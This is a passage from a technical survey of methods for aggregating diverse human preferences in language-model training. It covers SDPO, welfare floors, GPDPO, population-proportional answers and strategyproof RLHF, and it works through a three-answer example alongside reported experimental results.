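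The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, whom they placed in six overlapping groups based on traits such as age, expertise and having children. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured distortion on people held out of training. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning. Serving each coffee equally often, which requires no training, gave 1.12, so GLHF was only slightly better than that. Training one lottery for everyone had raised average satisfaction but made several groups worse off.

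In a second test, a language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 under GLHF, 1.36 under Nash learning and 1.74 for equal shares, which did worse because two of the six answers were factually wrong. In both tests, the researchers picked the groups after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and deliberately included some whose preferences differed from the average. The main results also used noise-free choices, for which the theory gives no guarantee, so the method did better than its bound. The researchers did not train a language model in either test, and such a model would have to choose among far more than six replies.

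## Improving the policy without making any ranker worse off

In Brodkey and colleagues' coffee test, training a single policy for everyone raised average satisfaction but made several groups worse off. Maximin training can also leave people worse off, because it protects only whoever is least satisfied. Developers could instead accept a new policy only if it serves every ranker at least as well as the old one, so they would never have to weigh one ranker's gain against another's loss.

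How much developers can change the policy without making any ranker worse off depends on what they know about the rankers' preferences. If they know only how each ranker orders the answers, few changes are certain to meet that condition. They can change more if they also know how much each answer is worth to each ranker, but if they are wrong about those values, a change they expected to help a ranker can hurt her.

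### Guarantees from rankings alone

Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, use only the rankers' orders. Their method, SDPO, looks for a policy π that *stochastically dominates* the starting policy π₀ for every ranker. This means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(y)]$$

for every reward *r* that is consistent with her order. Ranker 1, for example, orders the answers A, C, B. The new policy has to be at least as good for her if she values C almost as much as A, and also if she values it hardly more than B.

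Developers can compare probabilities instead of checking infinitely many rewards. Any reward consistent with ranker 1's order gives every output the value of B, adds some amount for A and C, and adds a further amount for A alone. Neither amount is negative, so her expected reward can't fall if neither the probability of A nor the combined probability of A and C falls. In general, the policy must give a ranker's top *k* outputs at least as much total probability as before, for every *k*.

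If no ranker's expected utility falls, neither does any measure of welfare that rises with people's utilities. The new policy therefore scores at least as high as the old one under the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules. The guarantee also doesn't require the rankers' utilities to share a unit or zero point, so tripling ranker 2's utilities doesn't affect it.

Other researchers have also used stochastic dominance in training. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues) trains a language model so that the rewards of preferred replies dominate those of rejected ones. *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of results under a new policy and the current one, over several objectives at once. SDPO instead requires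 dominance separately for each person.

### Where the probability goes

The simplest safe change is to move probability from one output to another that no ranker places lower. SDPO makes such changes on small samples of outputs and trains the policy to imitate the result:

1. Draw several outputs from the starting policy and have every ranker order them. Each output begins with the same weight.
2. Put the rankers in a random order. Each in turn takes the weight from all outputs that every ranker places below her own favorite, and gives it to that favorite.
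3. Repeat with other random orders of the rankers to get the target weights π\*.
4. Update the policy π<sub>θ</sub> to increase the average of

$$\sum_i \pi^*(y_i)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i).$$

The last step uses a version of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that makes each sampled output more likely in proportion to a score, which here is its target weight. A policy that fitted this objective perfectly would give each output its average target weight over all samples. It would also keep the guarantee that no ranker is worse off, because each target is at least as good for every ranker as the equal weights it started from, and those equal weights average to the starting policy over all samples. A neural network only fits the objective approximately, so the guarantee is also approximate after training.

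Suppose the starting policy in the three-answer case also produces a garbled answer D, which both rankers put last, and gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time. If D is worth −0.2 to each of them, the expected utilities depend as follows on which answer gets D's probability:

| D's quarter goes to | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D, as before | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A | 0.65 | 0.40 |
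| C | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| A and B equally | 0.525 | 0.525 |

Every change makes both rankers better off, so dominance alone doesn't determine which one to make. In SDPO, the ranker who comes first moves all of D's probability to her favorite, so A and B get equal shares on average. Giving all of it to C would be slightly better for both rankers, but developers can't tell this from their rankings. If developers enter all 100 customers as separate rankers, someone of ranker 1's type comes first 80% of the time. A then gets 80% of D's probability on average, for utilities of 0.60 and 0.45, and the larger group gets most of the gain.

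Moving probability only between outputs that everyone ranks in the same order also misses some safe changes. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time dominates the starting policy for both rankers, although it takes probability away from C. The change is equivalent to moving C's quarter to A and D's quarter to B for ranker 1, and to moving C's quarter to B and D's quarter to A for ranker 2.

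The paper's short description leaves open whether the rankers go on to their second choices in step 2. In one of its illustrations, two rankers order eight outputs and agree on 17 of the 28 pairs. Ranker 1's second choice is neither ranker's favorite, but both prefer it to her third, fourth and fifth choices. If only favorites can receive weight, those three outputs keep their weight in the target, even though both rankers would prefer to move it to her second choice.

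### The robot test

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated robot that moves across a plane from a start to a goal. Two simulated rankers, R1 and R2, both prefer short paths, but one doesn't mind the robot crossing certain gray regions and the other wants it to go around them. The starting policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both preferences.

They compared SDPO with two other methods. One maximized a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards, plus a bonus for varied paths. Developers would not normally know those true rewards. The other used self-play, in which a policy learns by competing against its own earlier outputs, much as in Nash learning.

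| | Weighted true rewards | Self-play | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for R1 | 0.843 | 1.800 | 0.620 |
| Gain for R2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | 0.438 |
| Gain in the average of both rewards | 0.549 | 1.772 | 1.090 |
| Favorable pairings for R1 | 79.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Favorable pairings for R2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate against the starting policy, R1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
| Win rate against the starting policy, R2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

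The gains are in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward. For the favorable pairings, the researchers took 100 paths from each policy and matched each new path with an old one so that the ranker preferred the new path as often as possible. A figure of 100% means the new paths dominate the old ones for that ranker. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, had already used matching to train a policy to imitate demonstrations that differ in kind.

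The third row uses its own standard deviation, so it is not the mean of the first two. SDPO's gain in that row, 1.090, is larger than its gain for either ranker because the average of the two rewards varied less from path to path than each reward did separately. All three columns are consistent with a correlation of about −0.5 between the rankers' rewards under the starting policy, so a path that pleased one ranker tended to displease the other.

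R2 lost even when the training used the true rewards, so errors in learning her preferences can't explain the loss. A weighted sum allows a gain for R1 to make up for R2's loss. The size of her loss is less informative, because a policy that maximized the equally weighted average would have scored at least as high on it as the other two policies, and this one scored lowest. Its paths all followed one route. Either its training stopped well short of the best policy or the researchers used unequal weights.

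Self-play is a better baseline for measuring how much the guarantee reduces the average gain. It raised the average by 1.772, compared with 1.090 for SDPO, so protecting R2 meant giving up 38% of the gain. The self-play policy rarely went around the gray regions, while SDPO produced both kinds of path and a range of compromises.

The experiment used a single task and two simulated rankers whose rankings contained no mistakes, and the results come without margins of error. No one has yet shown that the method works on a language model.

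### When the rankings are opposites

In the original three-answer case, SDPO can't change the policy. Ranker 1's order means A's probability can't fall and B's can't rise. Ranker 2's order means B's can't fall and A's can't rise. A and B must therefore both stay at one-third, which leaves one-third for C.

Yet always answering C would give each ranker 0.6, while the starting policy gives each 0.533. The rankings alone don't reveal this improvement because they would be the same if C were worth only 0.1 to each ranker. The starting policy would then be worth 0.37 to each, and switching to C would make both worse off. A guarantee that holds for every set of utilities consistent with the rankings therefore has to rule out that switch.

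Developers could learn more by asking each ranker whether she would rather have C for certain or a coin toss between A and B. If both rankers prefer C, moving one percentage point of probability from each of A and B to C helps them both, and developers can continue until the policy always answers C. This takes one extra question per ranker, but judging a gamble over replies is harder than comparing two replies.

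Unanimity also becomes rarer as the number of rankers grows. If people ordered replies at random, two of them would agree on half of all pairs and ten would agree on 0.2%. Real people agree much more than that, but mistakes alone can make unanimity rare. If 100 people all prefer one reply to another and each independently picks it 95% of the time, they all pick it only 0.6% of the time. Developers could treat each camp as one ranker and use its majority order, but the new policy could then be worse for dissenters within a camp.

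### Welfare floors

A *welfare floor* is a level below which no ranker's utility may fall. If developers know the rankers' utilities, they can maximize the weighted average of those utilities subject to such floors. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for a model that has to make many different choices.

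In their setup, the model faces a series of problems *z*, each a choice between two replies. Let α<sub>z</sub> be the list of differences between the two replies' features. Person *i* has a list of weights θ<sub>i</sub>, so the first reply is worth α<sub>z</sub> · θ<sub>i</sub> more to her than the second. The model has weights of its own, θ, and picks the first reply with probability σ(α<sub>z</sub> · θ). Compared with tossing a coin every time, it gives her

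$$U_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_i)\,\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\big]=\theta_i\cdot\psi(\theta),\qquad \psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\big].$$

Her weights θ<sub>i</sub> are the same for every problem, so they factor out of the average. The remaining factor is ψ, the *impact vector*, which measures how much more of each feature the model delivers on average than a coin toss would.

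For example, suppose the features are the two rankers' utilities and the model has to choose between A and B, whose feature difference is (1, −1). If the model picks A 80% of the time, its impact is 0.3 × (1, −1), or (0.3, −0.3). Compared with a coin toss, ranker 1, who cares only about the first feature, gains 0.3, and ranker 2 loses 0.3.

Doubling the impact doubles everyone's welfare, but doubling the model's weights θ does not, because the sigmoid function flattens out. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the attainable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, like the triangle in the three-answer case but usually with many more dimensions. Setting the probability separately for every problem would give the same shape. Each impact inside it comes from exactly one setting of the model's weights, ignoring any part of the weights that never affects a choice. Developers can therefore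 choose the welfare outcome first and then solve for the model. Impacts on the boundary require weights that grow without limit, so a real model can only come close to them.

Maximizing a weighted average over this shape is a linear program, and each floor adds one linear constraint. By the standard theory of linear programs, the best impact with floors also solves a problem without any, in which person *i*'s weight is

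$$w_i+\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\ge 0.$$

The extra weight η<sub>i</sub> can be positive only if person *i* ends up exactly at her floor. It is also the rate at which the weighted average falls as her floor rises. Raising the floor never lowers this rate.

The same reasoning applies to the three-answer case, where expected utilities are also linear in the policy. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a floor for ranker 2 gives the following results:

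| Floor for ranker 2 | Policy | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Weighted average | Ranker 2's effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | Half A, half C | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.533 |
| 0.533 (reference policy) | 1/9 A, 8/9 C | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.622 | 0.533 |
| 0.8 | Half C, half B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.2 |

With the floor at the reference policy's level, ranker 2's effective weight rises from 0.2 to 0.533, the value at which A and C tie when ranker 1's weight is 0.8. Raising the floor lowers the weighted average at a rate of 0.333, so an increase of 0.03 in the floor lowers the average by 0.01. Once the floor passes 0.6, the policy has to start answering B, and the rate jumps to 1. In the last row, ranker 1 is below his reference level of 0.533, so floors for both rankers would have ruled out that policy.

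When both rankers are guaranteed at least the utility they get from the reference policy, the policy improves on the reference, which SDPO couldn't do. But ranker 1 gets the entire gain, rising from 0.533 to 0.644 while ranker 2's utility stays the same, because extra utility counts for more when it goes to him. Nash welfare with the reference policy as the fallback split the gain between them, giving utilities of about 0.62 for ranker 1 and 0.57 for ranker 2.

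### Errors and lies about utilities

A floor protects ranker 2 only if developers estimate her utilities correctly. Suppose they estimate that C is worth 0.6 to her, but it is really worth 0.5. The reference policy gives her 0.5 and the new policy only 0.44, although the developers believe she has lost nothing. Because the new policy leaves her exactly at her floor, any overestimate of C's value to her would cause a loss. A cautious developer could set the floor somewhat above the reference level to allow for such errors.

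Ranker 2 could also gain by lying. If she claims that C is worth only 0.41 to her, the reference policy appears to give her 0.47. To reach that level on her reported utilities, the new policy has to answer C about 90% of the time and B about 10%. Her true utility is then 0.64 and ranker 1's is 0.54, nearly the reverse of the result when she reports honestly. Wojtowicz and colleagues study procedures in which nobody gains by lying, but welfare floors aren't among them.

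### The test on four datasets

They applied their methods to people's choices in four areas: who should receive a donated kidney, which organizations should receive surplus food, whom a self-driving car should spare in the Moral Machine survey, and which chatbot reply is better in the Community Alignment dataset. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and treated the result as that person's true preferences. The following table shows how well these models predicted choices not used to fit them, and how large the majority was on average across problems.

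| | People in the accuracy check | Comparisons per person | Features | Accuracy | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 480 | 5 | 87.8% | 83% |
| Food donations | 19 | 45 | 7 | 79.5% | 76% |
| Moral Machine | 200 | 69 | 20 | 60.1% | 70% |
| Community Alignment | 2,387 | 57 | 15 | 74.5% | 80% |

The average majority in Community Alignment is the same as in the three-answer case. The food donation data is more divided than it first appears, because people mostly agreed on which features were good but disagreed on how much each mattered. When the options had different strengths, this disagreement split them 76 to 24.

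Wojtowicz and colleagues report that, among the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, both maximizing average welfare and ordinary pooled training left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, by more as the floors rose toward the coin-toss level. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below their floors. Removing any one of them from the data would have let the policy move back toward the one that maximizes average welfare, which would have benefited everyone else. The pattern was much the same when each person's floor instead limited her loss to 5% of the most she could gain.

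These results are good evidence about what we give up by imposing floors, but not about whether floors protect people. The researchers measured each person's welfare with the same fitted preferences they used to set that person's floor, so no one could fall below it. A real annotator whose fitted preferences are wrong might still end up worse off. This seems likely for the Moral Machine, where the fitted models were often confident and wrong about new choices. Their average log loss was 1.0, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50–50.

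The method also assumes that utility is linear in the chosen features. To test this, the researchers added squared features, which let each additional unit of a feature matter less than the last. The richer models predicted kidney choices a little better, with 89.1% accuracy, but overfitted the food and Moral Machine data. On Community Alignment they were more accurate but had a worse log loss. If the richer models were right, deploying the linear policy would lose 0.9% to 4.0% of average welfare, depending on the dataset.

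That result is reassuring on average, but the floors are meant to protect each individual. On Community Alignment, the correlation between each person's welfare under the two models was 0.79, so some people's welfare must have changed considerably. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantees are only approximate if training changes the model's internal features. They calculated impacts directly from the choice data and did not train a language model.

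### Learning from pairs on which all rewards agree

*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) uses agreement between rewards in a different way, to get more training data from conflicting cases. It scores several responses to the same prompt on every reward. An earlier method discards any response that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. Xu and colleagues found that a discarded response is still often better than some other response on every reward, or worse than some other response on every reward.

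Suppose the group contains A, B, C and A′, a clumsier version of A that is worth 0.9 to ranker 1 and 0 to ranker 2. The average utility is 0.625 for ranker 1 and 0.4 for ranker 2. Each answer is above average for one ranker and below average for the other, so the earlier method would discard all four. But ranker 1 prefers A to A′ and ranker 2 values them equally, so developers can teach the policy to prefer A to A′ without making either ranker worse off.

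GPDPO finds every pair in which one response is at least as good on all rewards and better on at least one. For pairs that include a discarded response, it adds a loss similar to DPO's:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\lambda\,[\,u(y_w)-u(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the better response, and *u*(*y*) is the average over the tokens of *y* of how much their log-probability has risen since the responses were sampled. If one response in the pair was not discarded, the loss leaves it alone and changes only the other. The rest of the training proceeds as before on the responses that the filter kept.

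The filter and the pairs complement each other in the three-answer case. None of A, B and C is better than another for both rankers, so there are no pairs to learn from. But C is above average for both, so the filter keeps it and the policy learns to give it more often. The filter uses the size of each ranker's utilities, so it can reach a compromise that rankings alone can't justify.

Xu and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 language models to call software tools, with rewards for correctness, length and, in some runs, format. On 597 test questions, the models trained with GPDPO answered 63% to 66% correctly, depending on the model and the rewards. GPDPO beat the best competing method by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points in the four comparisons. Each result comes from one evaluation of one selected training run, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so no single comparison is convincing.

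The researchers also tried choosing the better response in each pair by its total reward instead of requiring the rewards to agree. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.8%, slightly below the 62.5% of the earlier method, which used no pairs. This suggests that agreement between the rewards matters, not just the extra training data, though this result also comes from a single run.

All these conflicts are between rewards that the designers wrote, not between people. About 87% to 88% of discarded responses had at least one pair on which the rewards agreed, but agreement is easy because the format reward has only two values and ties are common. Two people with opposite views would probably agree on fewer pairs. A reward could also still fall under this method, since the added loss is only part of the training objective.

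### The problem of an unfair starting point

Requiring that nobody lose protects whatever people already have, whether or not they should have it. Suppose the company in the three-answer case had first pooled its labels with λ = 0.25, which gave the rankers utilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and only then decided to allow no losses. Ranker 2 would stay near zero, because any noticeable gain for her would require a loss for ranker 1. If the company had made the same decision before pooling, ranker 2 would have kept at least 0.533. Sen's objection to bargaining from an unjust fallback applies equally here.

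The policy before preference training may not be a fair starting point either. Almost all the models in Zhang and colleagues' sample leaned secular and self-expressive, so people who prefer such replies would start with an advantage. A rule against making any ranker worse off would let them block a change that served others better. It would also protect someone who values help with a scam, unless the developers had already ruled out such help for everyone.

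The problem gets worse if each release sets the floors for the next. After one round with floors at the reference policy, ranker 1 has a utility of 0.644 and ranker 2 has 0.533, and the policy is on the Pareto frontier. If those utilities become the new floors, no later release can raise ranker 2's utility. If the floors stay at the original 0.533, developers can still choose any point on the frontier between (0.644, 0.533) and (0.533, 0.644).

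Wojtowicz and colleagues' usual baseline is a coin toss between the two available replies, so it depends on those replies but not on the current policy. The Community Alignment replies came from a model told to represent diverse values, so a coin toss between them gives several outlooks a chance of being chosen. A coin toss between two ordinary chatbot replies would usually choose between two versions of the same outlook.

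Developers can also let people lose something when others gain enough. In a version that Wojtowicz and colleagues call *public spirit*, a person accepts a loss from the baseline if

$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{her loss}\;\le\;\gamma\times\text{the gain in weighted average utility}.$$

At γ = 0, a ranker accepts no loss, and at γ = 0.5, she accepts losing up to as much as the weighted average gains. Suppose the current policy always answers A, and the two rankers have equal weight. If the policy switched to C, ranker 1 would lose 0.4 and the average would rise by 0.1, so the rule permits the switch only if γ is at least 0.8. With the original weights of 80% and 20%, the switch would lower the average, and no value of γ below 1 would permit it. Developers therefore have to decide how much each ranker counts in order to move away from an unfair starting point, even though refusing all losses seemed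 to avoid that decision.

The case for a floor is stronger when people can leave. For Critch's two nations, the floor is what each could get from an AI system of its own. Even if that floor is unfair, a shared system has to meet it, because a nation offered less could build its own. A chatbot company has less reason to treat its current policy as a floor, since a customer who leaves after an update would get a competitor's chatbot, or a school counselor if her school has one, rather than the old policy.

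## Proportional answers and separate policies

A welfare floor protects ranker 2 only if developers know roughly what each answer is worth to her. They can avoid needing this information by having the policy give each ranker's favorite answer roughly in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. This doesn't require a common scale of utility, and every ranker's favorite still appears. The drawback is that the policy may leave out a compromise because it is nobody's favorite.

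### Drawing a ranker at random

In a *random dictatorship*, developers pick one person uniformly at random and give the answer that person ranks first. In the three-answer case, this gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, for expected utilities of (0.8, 0.2). Ranker 2 does better than under a policy that always answers A, but much worse than under the reference policy, which gave her 0.533.

A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time is worth the same 0.8 to ranker 1 and 0.3 to ranker 2. Random dictatorship misses this improvement because it never picks C, which nobody ranks first. It would not pick C even if C were worth 0.95 to both rankers.

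The expected utilities are the same whether developers hold one draw before release or a new one for each conversation, but customers would notice the difference. With a new draw each time, a student who asks five times will probably read about the Pell Grant at least once. With a single draw, there is an 80% chance that nobody ever will.

Developers also have to know people's first choices, which they can't infer from win rates. The populations with two and three camps described earlier had identical win rates, but C was nobody's favorite in one and the favorite of 20% in the other. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of populations to prove that no method that uses only win rates can reproduce random dictatorship.

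### Proportional answers from win rates

Kim and colleagues therefore look for the closest substitute. Let *q*<sub>i</sub> be answer *i*'s lowest win rate against any other answer. Someone who ranks *i* first prefers it to every opponent, so the share of people who rank it first can't exceed *q*<sub>i</sub>. The method gives each answer a probability in proportion to this upper limit:

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{q_i}{\sum_j q_j}.$$

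In the three-answer case, A's lowest win rate is 80% and B's is 20%. C beats B 80% of the time but beats A only 20% of the time, so its score is also 20%. Dividing by the total of 1.2 gives the following policy:

| | A | C | B | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Population-proportional method | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Half A, half C | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

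C gets a sixth of the probability only because the win rates are consistent with a fifth of people ranking it first. Its share does not depend on how much the rankers value it. The policy is still inside the frontier, since giving A 42% of the time and C 58% would be worth the same 0.77 to ranker 1 and more to ranker 2, at 0.35.

Kim and colleagues prove that the method satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: if someone moves an answer up in her ranking, its probability doesn't fall.
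- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone ranks one answer above another, the better one gets at least as much probability.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: each answer gets at least some fixed fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. Here α is 1/1.2, or 83%.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a group with population share *w* can't push its favorite above (1 + *w*)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

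Standard RLHF and Nash learning, both without a KL penalty, fail the last two. When people split 55/45 between two answers, both methods always give the majority's answer, while the proportional method gives the two answers 55% and 45% of the time. This example also shows why no proportional method can always choose an answer that beats every other by majority vote. Developers who want something in between can multiply each *q*<sub>i</sub> by exp(κ*q*<sub>i</sub>) before normalizing. (The original writes β for κ.) At κ = 5, the three-answer policy gives A 98% of the time.

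The value of α depends on the population, and no method that uses only win rates can guarantee an α above 2/*M* with *M* answers, which is 20% with ten answers. If every pair splits evenly, the labels give no reason to favor any answer, even though half the people might rank one answer first and the other half might rank it last.

Mislabeled comparisons could be a bigger problem in practice. Suppose we add 100 garbled answers to the three-answer case, and labeling errors make each one win 5% of its comparisons with its strongest opponent. Their scores add up to 5, so the formula gives them 81% of the probability and leaves A with 13%. Developers would have to remove bad answers first, or apply the formula to a few types of answer.

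Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. RLHF's recommendation beat a randomly chosen movie 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional method. But RLHF gave some people's favorite movie zero probability, while the proportional method gave every favorite at least 49% of its proportional share.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on two simulated groups in an 80/20 ratio. In the style test, the groups wanted friendly or unfriendly replies. In the expertise test, they wanted replies for an elementary school student or a PhD student. For each group, the researchers compared the share of replies it favored with its share of the population. The lowest ratio between the two was 0.50 for style, compared with 0.38 under DPO, and 0.14 for expertise, compared with 0.13. Both results are far below 1, which in theory the ratio should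 be when there are only two kinds of reply. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into kinds, and the researchers note that this added noise to the measurements. The method takes about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

### When pooled training acts like a random labeler

Pooled training already shares out answers in one special case. In 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that when a system chooses between two options, pooled training can have the same expected effect on each person's welfare as picking a labeler at random for each problem and following that person's label.

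Recall that their model picks the first option in problem *z* with probability σ(α<sub>z</sub> · θ), where α<sub>z</sub> lists the differences between the two options' features. Let θ̂ be the weights fitted to the pooled labels, and μ<sub>z</sub> the share of labels that favor the first option. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\hat\theta)\,\alpha_z\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mu_z\,\alpha_z\big].$$

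Apart from a shared constant, the left-hand side is the average amount of each feature the model delivers, and the right-hand side is the amount a random labeler would deliver. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, so each person values the two procedures equally. The proof assumes that problems after release come in the same mix as in training.

Suppose a system must repeatedly choose between two of the three answers, each pair is equally common, and the labels are noise-free. The fitted rewards are 0.97, 0 and −0.97, as before.

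| | Random labeler | Pooled training, λ = 1 | Pooled training, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A over C | 80% | 73% | 98% |
| Picks C over B | 80% | 73% | 98% |
| Picks A over B | 80% | 87% | 99.96% |
| Ranker 1's average utility | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Ranker 2's average utility | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

At λ = 1, the fitted model's rate is wrong for every pair, but the errors cancel for both rankers. At λ = 0.25, the errors no longer cancel, and ranker 2 loses more than a third of her utility.

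The theorem is compatible with the near-certain majority answers described earlier because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the system uses the fitted choice probabilities directly. If the reference policy gives both options equally often, this is equivalent to setting λ = 1. A weaker KL penalty divides the reward differences by a smaller λ, which is equivalent to multiplying θ̂ by 1/λ. The choices then become nearly certain, which helps people who tend to agree with the fitted model and hurts those who tend to disagree.

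The equivalence also doesn't carry over exactly to a system that writes its own replies. With all three answers available, pooled training at λ = 1 gave A 66% of the time, not 80%. Setting λ = 1 to get proportional answers would also reproduce the labelers' mistakes along with their disagreements. If 5% of labels favor a garbled reply over a good one, a system choosing between the two would pick the garbled one 5% of the time.

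### Why rankers might misreport

Any rule that uses rankings or utilities may give people a reason to misstate them. When developers maximize average utility with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, ranker 2 can switch the policy from A to C by reporting utilities three times as large as her real ones, or to B by reporting them seven times as large. Ranker 1 can exaggerate too, and the outcome then depends on who exaggerates more.

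With pairwise labels, a ranker exaggerates by choosing more consistently than her preferences warrant. Suppose there are two options, A and B, with λ = 1, and both rankers have choice sharpness β = 1, so each picks her favorite 73% of the time. The trained policy then answers B 36% of the time. If ranker 2 starts picking B every time, B's share rises to 42%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their two-option setting, a ranker always benefits more by exaggerating more, as long as labels are noisy.

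If labels are noise-free, nobody can exaggerate their preferences any further, and pooled training then provably gives them no reason to lie. This result again depends on using the fitted probabilities directly. Pretending to prefer C to B worked for Ranker 2 earlier because a weak KL penalty made the policy give the top-scoring answer almost every time.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, a single labeler can make a policy trained for average welfare almost worthless by claiming to care greatly about a feature that matters to nobody. They also prove that a labeler can gain by lying under MaxMin-RLHF.

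Random dictatorship is *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because a ranker's report matters only if developers draw her, and then she gets what she asked for. Developers must decide in advance how likely each person is to be drawn, and they must stop people from opening extra accounts to improve their chances.

### What honesty costs

Strategyproofness can greatly reduce average welfare. Suppose ten people each have a different favorite worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to all of them. Random dictatorship gives each person an expected utility of only 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the highest possible average welfare. Random dictatorship guarantees that fraction if no utility is negative, because each person gets her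 favorite with probability at least 1/*k*.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship's worst-case loss is unbounded. The two results are compatible because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss, so it can be negative. Suppose 90 people value the first of two replies at 0.1 more than the second, and 10 people value the second at 1 more than the first. Always choosing the second reply gives a total welfare 0.5 higher than a coin toss. Random dictatorship picks the first reply 90% of the time, so its expected total is 0.4 lower than a coin toss.

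Their four datasets contain nothing this extreme. Random dictatorship lost 16% of the welfare-maximizing policy's gain over a coin toss for kidney allocation, 26% for Community Alignment, 31% for food donations and 42% for the Moral Machine. The loss was smaller where larger majorities agreed. These losses are still substantial for a method whose main advantage is that it gives labelers no reason to lie, and developers would need some evidence that their labelers do lie to justify using it.

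When each problem has only two options and people's utilities add up across problems, majority voting on each problem is strategyproof too. It avoids the lottery, but in the three-answer case ranker 1 would win every vote.

The population-proportional method leaves some incentive to lie but limits the gain. If ranker 1 pretends to prefer B to C, C loses every comparison with B and falls to a score of zero. The policy becomes 80% A and 20% B, which raises ranker 1's utility from 0.77 to 0.80 and lowers ranker 2's from 0.27 to 0.20. Under the sharper form of the bound, 80% is the most ranker 1 can get for A by lying. Kim and colleagues measure manipulation by the probability of a group's favorite answer, so they don't count what the group gains or loses on its other choices.

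### Payments and medians

Another way to discourage lying is to charge for it. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines labelers' reported probabilities using a mechanism that draws on auction theory. In a standard mechanism of this type, each person pays an amount equal to the loss her report causes everyone else. If ranker 2 exaggerates until the policy switches from A to B, ranker 1 loses 0.8 in weighted utility, so ranker 2 pays 0.8. B is worth only 0.2 to her in the same units, so she is worse off for lying.

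Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. In the three-answer case they would also be unfair, because ranker 2's group has less money. A student who can't afford college without a grant can't bid much for information about it, however badly she needs it.

Their own method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, uses no payments. It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate linear reward to each labeler's comparisons, along with a range of weights that the data can't rule out.
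2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights, and repeat this for every combination of weights within those ranges.
3. Score each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these medians.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five labelers give a feature weights of −1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 2, the average is 0.4 and the median is 0.3. If the last labeler claims 20 instead of 2, the average rises to 4 but the median stays at 0.3.

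The method is only approximately strategyproof because developers estimate the weights from limited data. One term in the bound on its welfare loss grows with the number of labelers and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each provides. If the number of labelers doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

The guarantees also assume that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. This rules out a direct conflict like the one between rankers 1 and 2. If the features are the two rankers' utilities, the attainable levels form a triangle, and more of one eventually means less of the other. If 80% of labelers are like ranker 1, the median weights are the same as his and the method would always answer A, because using the median to limit the influence of liars also limits the influence of an honest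 minority.

### Training a set of policies

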